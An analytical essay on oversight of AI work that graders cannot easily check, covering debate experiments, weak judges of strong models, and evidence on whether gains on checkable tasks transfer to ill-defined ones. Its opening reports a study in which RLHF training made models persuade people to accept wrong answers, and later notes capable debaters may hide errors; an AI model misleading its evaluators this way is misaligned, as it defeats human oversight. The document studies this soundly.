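All these methods assume that the grader can recognise good work if they examine it closely enough. If the work is beyond the grader's expertise, they may not be able to tell a correct answer from a persuasive but wrong one.

Training can make this worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), trained models with rewards based on human judgments and gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The training made people more likely to approve an answer but didn't make the answers more accurate. After the training, people accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on questions about a long text and 18 points more often on programming problems. More time would surely have helped them, but a minister reading about flood modelling doesn't have more time and may lack the background to check the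 answers.

One response is to break the work into parts that are easy to check. Epoch AI uses the same principle in a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems. Each contributor writes a program that can recognise a solution, so the grader doesn't need to know how to find one. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking, says the difficulty is thinking of interesting problems whose solutions a program can verify.

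A briefing is harder to divide into parts that can be checked separately. An official can check its sums, confirm that its sources exist, and ask an engineer about the flood model. The briefing may pass all these checks and still answer the wrong question, because none of them covers the choice of question.

Debate is meant for claims that nobody can check step by step. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one, so the judge would only need to follow the argument. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that only the debaters could read and quote from. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from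 60% to 88% and that of model judges from 48% to 76%.

Those stories contained a definite answer, and the judges could trust that the quotations were real. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of questions. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge hadn't seen, but results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information and the debaters were only more capable. The second case is closer to an expert system advising a minister. Both trials used models much weaker than today's. Today's models could be better at exposing errors, but also at hiding them.

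An evaluator who waits for results doesn't have to judge the argument. If the briefing recommends protecting one town first, the next flood will provide some evidence about whether that was wise. But the flood may not come for twenty years, and bad advice can turn out well by luck. If one adviser's recommendations succeed 70% of the time and another's 60%, an evaluator would need about 350 results from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. A ministry may not build that many flood defences in a generation, although a company testing advertisements can collect that many results in an afternoon.

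## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to ill-defined ones

A ministry that can't collect 350 results from each adviser has to rely on indirect evidence. Agents have become much better at coding and mathematics, so they may also have become better at advising ministers. When training improves an agent's performance on tasks where a program can check success, how much does performance improve on other tasks?

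Researchers disagree about whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to ill-defined ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has so far followed the same curve. The philosopher Toby Ord, who attributed this view to Anthropic in June 2026, thinks that AI performance on ill-defined work improves less and may level off at a lower point. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

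These views are harder to tell apart than they sound, because benchmark points don't have equal units. Suppose that an agent's odds of success double every three months on both kinds of task, but that ill-defined tasks run exactly a year behind:

| Month | Checkable tasks | Ill-defined tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 0.4% | 5.5 |
| 12 | 50.0% | 5.9% | 44.1 |
| 18 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 60.0 |
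| 24 | 94.1% | 50.0% | 44.1 |
| 36 | 99.6% | 94.1% | 5.5 |

Both kinds of task follow the same curve, but ill-defined tasks follow it later, so the gap between their scores grows over the first eighteen months and closes over the next eighteen. The delay in months is a better guide than the gap in points, which depends on the period observed. If Anthropic is right, the delay stays roughly constant. If ill-defined tasks are falling further behind, the delay gets longer, and if progress on them levels off, they never reach the level that checkable tasks have already passed.

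### Anthropic's evidence for a single curve

Anthropic's main evidence comes from its engineers' own sessions with Claude. The most open-ended category covers problems that nobody has clearly specified, where even the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like. By May 2026 Claude was succeeding in 76% of these sessions, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one session, Claude investigated why a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. It tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed the fix. The work took about two hours and would normally take two or three days.

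That is impressive, but the problem was open-ended only at the start. Once Claude had changed the flag, anyone could see whether the jobs still crashed, and a minister's briefing can't be checked that way. Another Claude model also decided which sessions had succeeded, and the Center for AI Safety found with freelance projects that AI judges can be too generous to polished work. Anthropic also acknowledges that monthly changes in the mix of tasks can move the success rate in the short term.

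A second test comes closer to measuring judgment. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A Claude model with access to how the session ended then chose between that suggestion and the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

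Neither figure shows that Claude has better judgment than a researcher, because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had chosen badly. The rise is more informative, though with 129 moments each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The task is also more checkable than it looks, because the judge knew which direction had worked.

Anthropic's most impressive results come from tasks with numeric goals. When it asked models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, the average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. In another project, agents were asked to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between a known floor and a known ceiling, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed all the experiments, but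 people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

The company is more cautious than the phrase "same curve" suggests. It reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose, and says it is unclear whether today's training methods can close them. It also notes that models once failed to explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles and then learned to, so "research taste" may be one more thing that AI is bad at for a while. This comparison is a reason not to assume that the gap is permanent, but a joke usually has an explanation that most people accept, while a choice of research direction may take years to prove right or wrong.

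Anthropic also argues that AI could greatly speed up research without such taste. If setting directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and agents take over everything else, the researcher could steer 20 times as much work. This is an upper limit because somebody still has to read the results, and Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck.

### Why ill-defined work might improve more slowly

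The usual explanation for a gap between checkable and ill-defined tasks is that checkable tasks make it easier to get a training signal. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI progress at about the time the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, appeared in 2024. Epoch warned that the acceleration might not extend to tasks that are harder to verify, because programming and mathematics are natural targets for the kind of training used on reasoning models.

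If that is the whole explanation, better graders should shrink the gap. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue instead that models lack a training signal for mental functions that shape people's behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as monitoring one's own thinking or finding the best explanation for a puzzling fact. A finished briefing, for example, contains little trace of the three approaches its author considered and dropped, so a model trained on finished briefings would miss part of the skill even if every briefing came with a perfect grade. They propose this as an explanation and a research programme, and also argue that current benchmarks mostly measure what AI has already mastered.

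Kapoor and colleagues base their claim partly on a direct test. Their project CRUX gives agents long, messy tasks, and one of the first was open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. This is better evidence about ill-defined work than a debugging session, because the agents had to produce research that experts would value. But one round of rejections only shows that a gap existed at the time, and it would take at least one more round to show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

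### METR's judgment tasks

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, covers both checkable and ill-defined tasks. According to the rest of its title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows roughly tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months.

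This side of the comparison is fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler found that an error in the human completion times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but hardly affect the doubling time. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and mean that the true doubling time differs from the estimate.

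METR also gave models tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of them useful. METR's own posts use the term "borderline-useful", so some designs may have come close. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

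These results make it hard to argue that AI has reached the same level in judgment as in coding. They are weaker evidence about how fast its judgment is improving. If a model's judgment is below human level today, it could be six months behind the model's coding ability or ten years behind. Designing an evaluation is also an unusually demanding test, since most people who work with AI couldn't design one that METR would use. The gap might be smaller on a more ordinary ill-defined task, such as the minister's briefing.

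### Research tasks inside OpenAI

The best figures on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). When agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March.

We can compare this rise with METR's trend. In the formula for the time horizon *h*, an agent's odds of completing a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)<sup>*β*</sup>. If *h* doubled every 3.6 months, it would be 3.9 times as long after seven months. With a *β* of about 0.8 to 1, as in METR's earlier models, this would multiply the odds by between 2.8 and 3.9. OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% multiplies them by about 2.9. On this rough comparison, agents improved on OpenAI's real tasks about as fast as on METR's artificial ones, or slightly more slowly. Researchers probably hand over harder work as agents improve, which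 would hide some of the progress.

Results also varied widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs and a 75% failure rate for writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. If success depended only on checkability, agents should do better at inference code, because a program can test its output and speed, whereas monitoring a training run requires judging whether an odd-looking curve matters. But monitoring also involves a lot of routine checking, and inference code has to fit into a large existing system and use the hardware efficiently. The two jobs differ in too many ways for their success rates to show what checkability contributes.

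OpenAI's tasks are also better defined than the word "research" suggests. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. The 46% therefore covers work done after somebody had handled the most ill-defined part of the job, choosing and describing the task.

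### How much of the gap comes from something else

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. Naam compares estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The benchmark-based estimate for the leading models in September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work.

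Messiness may not explain all of this difference. The 26.7 hours was reconstructed from a general index of capabilities, not measured on OpenAI's or Google's agents. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks were impossible, and even a few impossible tasks can greatly lower an 80% horizon. Suppose an agent completes 90% of the feasible ten-minute tasks, but 15% of all tasks can't be done, perhaps because the data no longer exist. Its overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%, so its 80% horizon is below ten minutes however well it does on longer tasks.

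OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. They imply that success falls from 80% at 12 minutes to 46% at about three hours, fifteen times as long. On METR's tasks, the same increase in length would reduce success from 80% to between 21% and 33%. So length matters less in OpenAI's work, and something else must be causing many of the failures on short tasks. Impossible requests would cause such failures, and so would missing context, such as a decision two researchers made over lunch. Neither is the same as an ill-defined goal. For example, a request to fix a bug may have a clear test of success and still depend on a conversation the agent never saw.

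Unreliable grading also makes progress on vague tasks look smaller. The agreement rate in GDPval suggests that an expert picks the better of two versions about 82% of the time. Suppose a new model's briefings are actually better than a professional's in 70% of cases, up from 50% for the old model. Experts would prefer the new model's briefings to the professional's in 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.18 of comparisons, or about 63%. A true gain of 20 points would look like a gain of 13, whereas a grader without such errors, like a proof checker, would record all 20. Random errors shrink every gain by the same proportion, so they can explain slower measured progress but not a plateau.

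OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark has a different problem with its scale. *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style science questions and 25% on research questions. Olympiad medallists wrote the 100 short-answer questions, and scientists wrote the 60 research questions, each with a ten-point rubric. GPT-5 graded both sets, and a research answer counted as correct if it earned at least 7 points.

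The threshold exaggerates differences in ability. If a rubric has ten one-point items and a model meets each one independently with the same probability, its score on the benchmark would be:

| Share of rubric items met | Answers with at least 7 points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 54% | 25% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 80% | 88% |

GPT-5.2's 25% could therefore mean that it met slightly more than half of the items, which sounds much less like failure. This conversion is only rough, because real items are related to one another and some allow half points. The threshold could also make scores jump suddenly later, since a model that met 80% of the items would score 88%.

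The GPT-5.2 results are mainly of historical interest, because they are a year old and several generations of models have followed. The research questions were also well defined, since each was self-contained and its author had listed in advance what a good answer would include. OpenAI noted that the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can think of a new hypothesis, the part of research where the goal is usually vaguest.

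### Experiments on what training transfers

None of these comparisons can show that skill carried over from checkable training. Developers also train models directly on ill-defined work, using human judgments and rubrics, so Claude could have improved at open-ended tasks even if its coding practice had no effect on them. To test for carryover, an experiment has to change only the checkable training.

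In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other areas. They examined more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics hadn't improved much elsewhere. They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, also improved in other areas, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general ability.

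The same mathematics problems can help or harm a model's other skills, depending on how it learns from them. This may be because reinforcement learning adjusts answers the model already produces, while imitation pulls it towards another model's habits. But most of the other tests, such as science questions, coding and planning puzzles, were also scored automatically, so the experiment is good evidence of transfer between checkable tasks but weak evidence about ill-defined ones such as briefings.

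Writing seems to benefit less. For *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI asked people to compare answers to open-ended requests from o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and GPT-4o, without telling them which model wrote which. People strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. The models differed in more than their training on checkable tasks, so this isn't a controlled test, but the result fits the theory of a missing signal.

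*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) also found that training on verifiable rewards carries over only to a limited extent to open-ended requests such as outlining an essay or planning meals. Its method still has the model reason before answering, but scores the answer with a reward model trained on human preferences instead of an answer key. Across 40 training runs on two small models, this method beat ordinary training from human preferences by 3 to 7 points on conversation tests and by 1 to 3 points on tasks such as creative writing.

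Thinking before answering also helped on vague tasks once the reward covered them. This suggests that the training method carries over better than the skills learned on checkable tasks, and that progress on ill-defined work depends heavily on how good the judges are. But the scores came mostly from judge models, and an agent that learns to score well with one judge model may also score well with another without writing anything a person would prefer. The models in all three studies were far weaker than today's, and larger models may generalise more.

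### What would settle the question

To compare rates of improvement, evaluators need a fixed set of ill-defined tasks and several generations of models. Experts would compare the work without knowing which model produced it. They would compare it all at the same time, because standards drift when people grade each generation as it comes out. They would also grade work by professionals to show the human level. Epoch AI's tests of its own staff's work come close to this, but the two rounds were only a month apart.

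Evaluators could then measure the delay. Suppose the 2026 models do as well on briefings, relative to professionals, as the 2025 models did on programming, and the 2027 models do as well on briefings as the 2026 models did on programming. The delay would have stayed at one year, as Anthropic's view predicts. If the 2027 models only matched the programming level of mid-2025, the delay would have grown to a year and a half, and Kapoor and colleagues would be right about the direction. Testing Ord's suggestion of a lower plateau would require results from more years. Scores on briefings would have to level off below the professional level while scores on checkable tasks of similar length and context kept rising. Even then, a better judge or a new training method might cause briefing scores to rise again.

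The tasks should also come in pairs that differ only in how checkable they are. For example, an agent could calculate which towns a given flood would reach and, in a separate task, recommend which town to protect first, with the same files on flood defences and four hours for each. If it fails at both, the cause is probably the context or the length of the task. If it calculates well but recommends badly, the ill-defined goal is the more likely cause.

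Even that wouldn't show whether the skill came from checkable training. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of a current model, give both the same training from human judgments but one much more practice in mathematics and code, and have experts compare their briefings blind. Only a few companies have the models and computing power to do this at full scale. They could do it more cheaply by comparing briefings written by versions of a model that they already save during training, from before and after a stage that used only checkable rewards.
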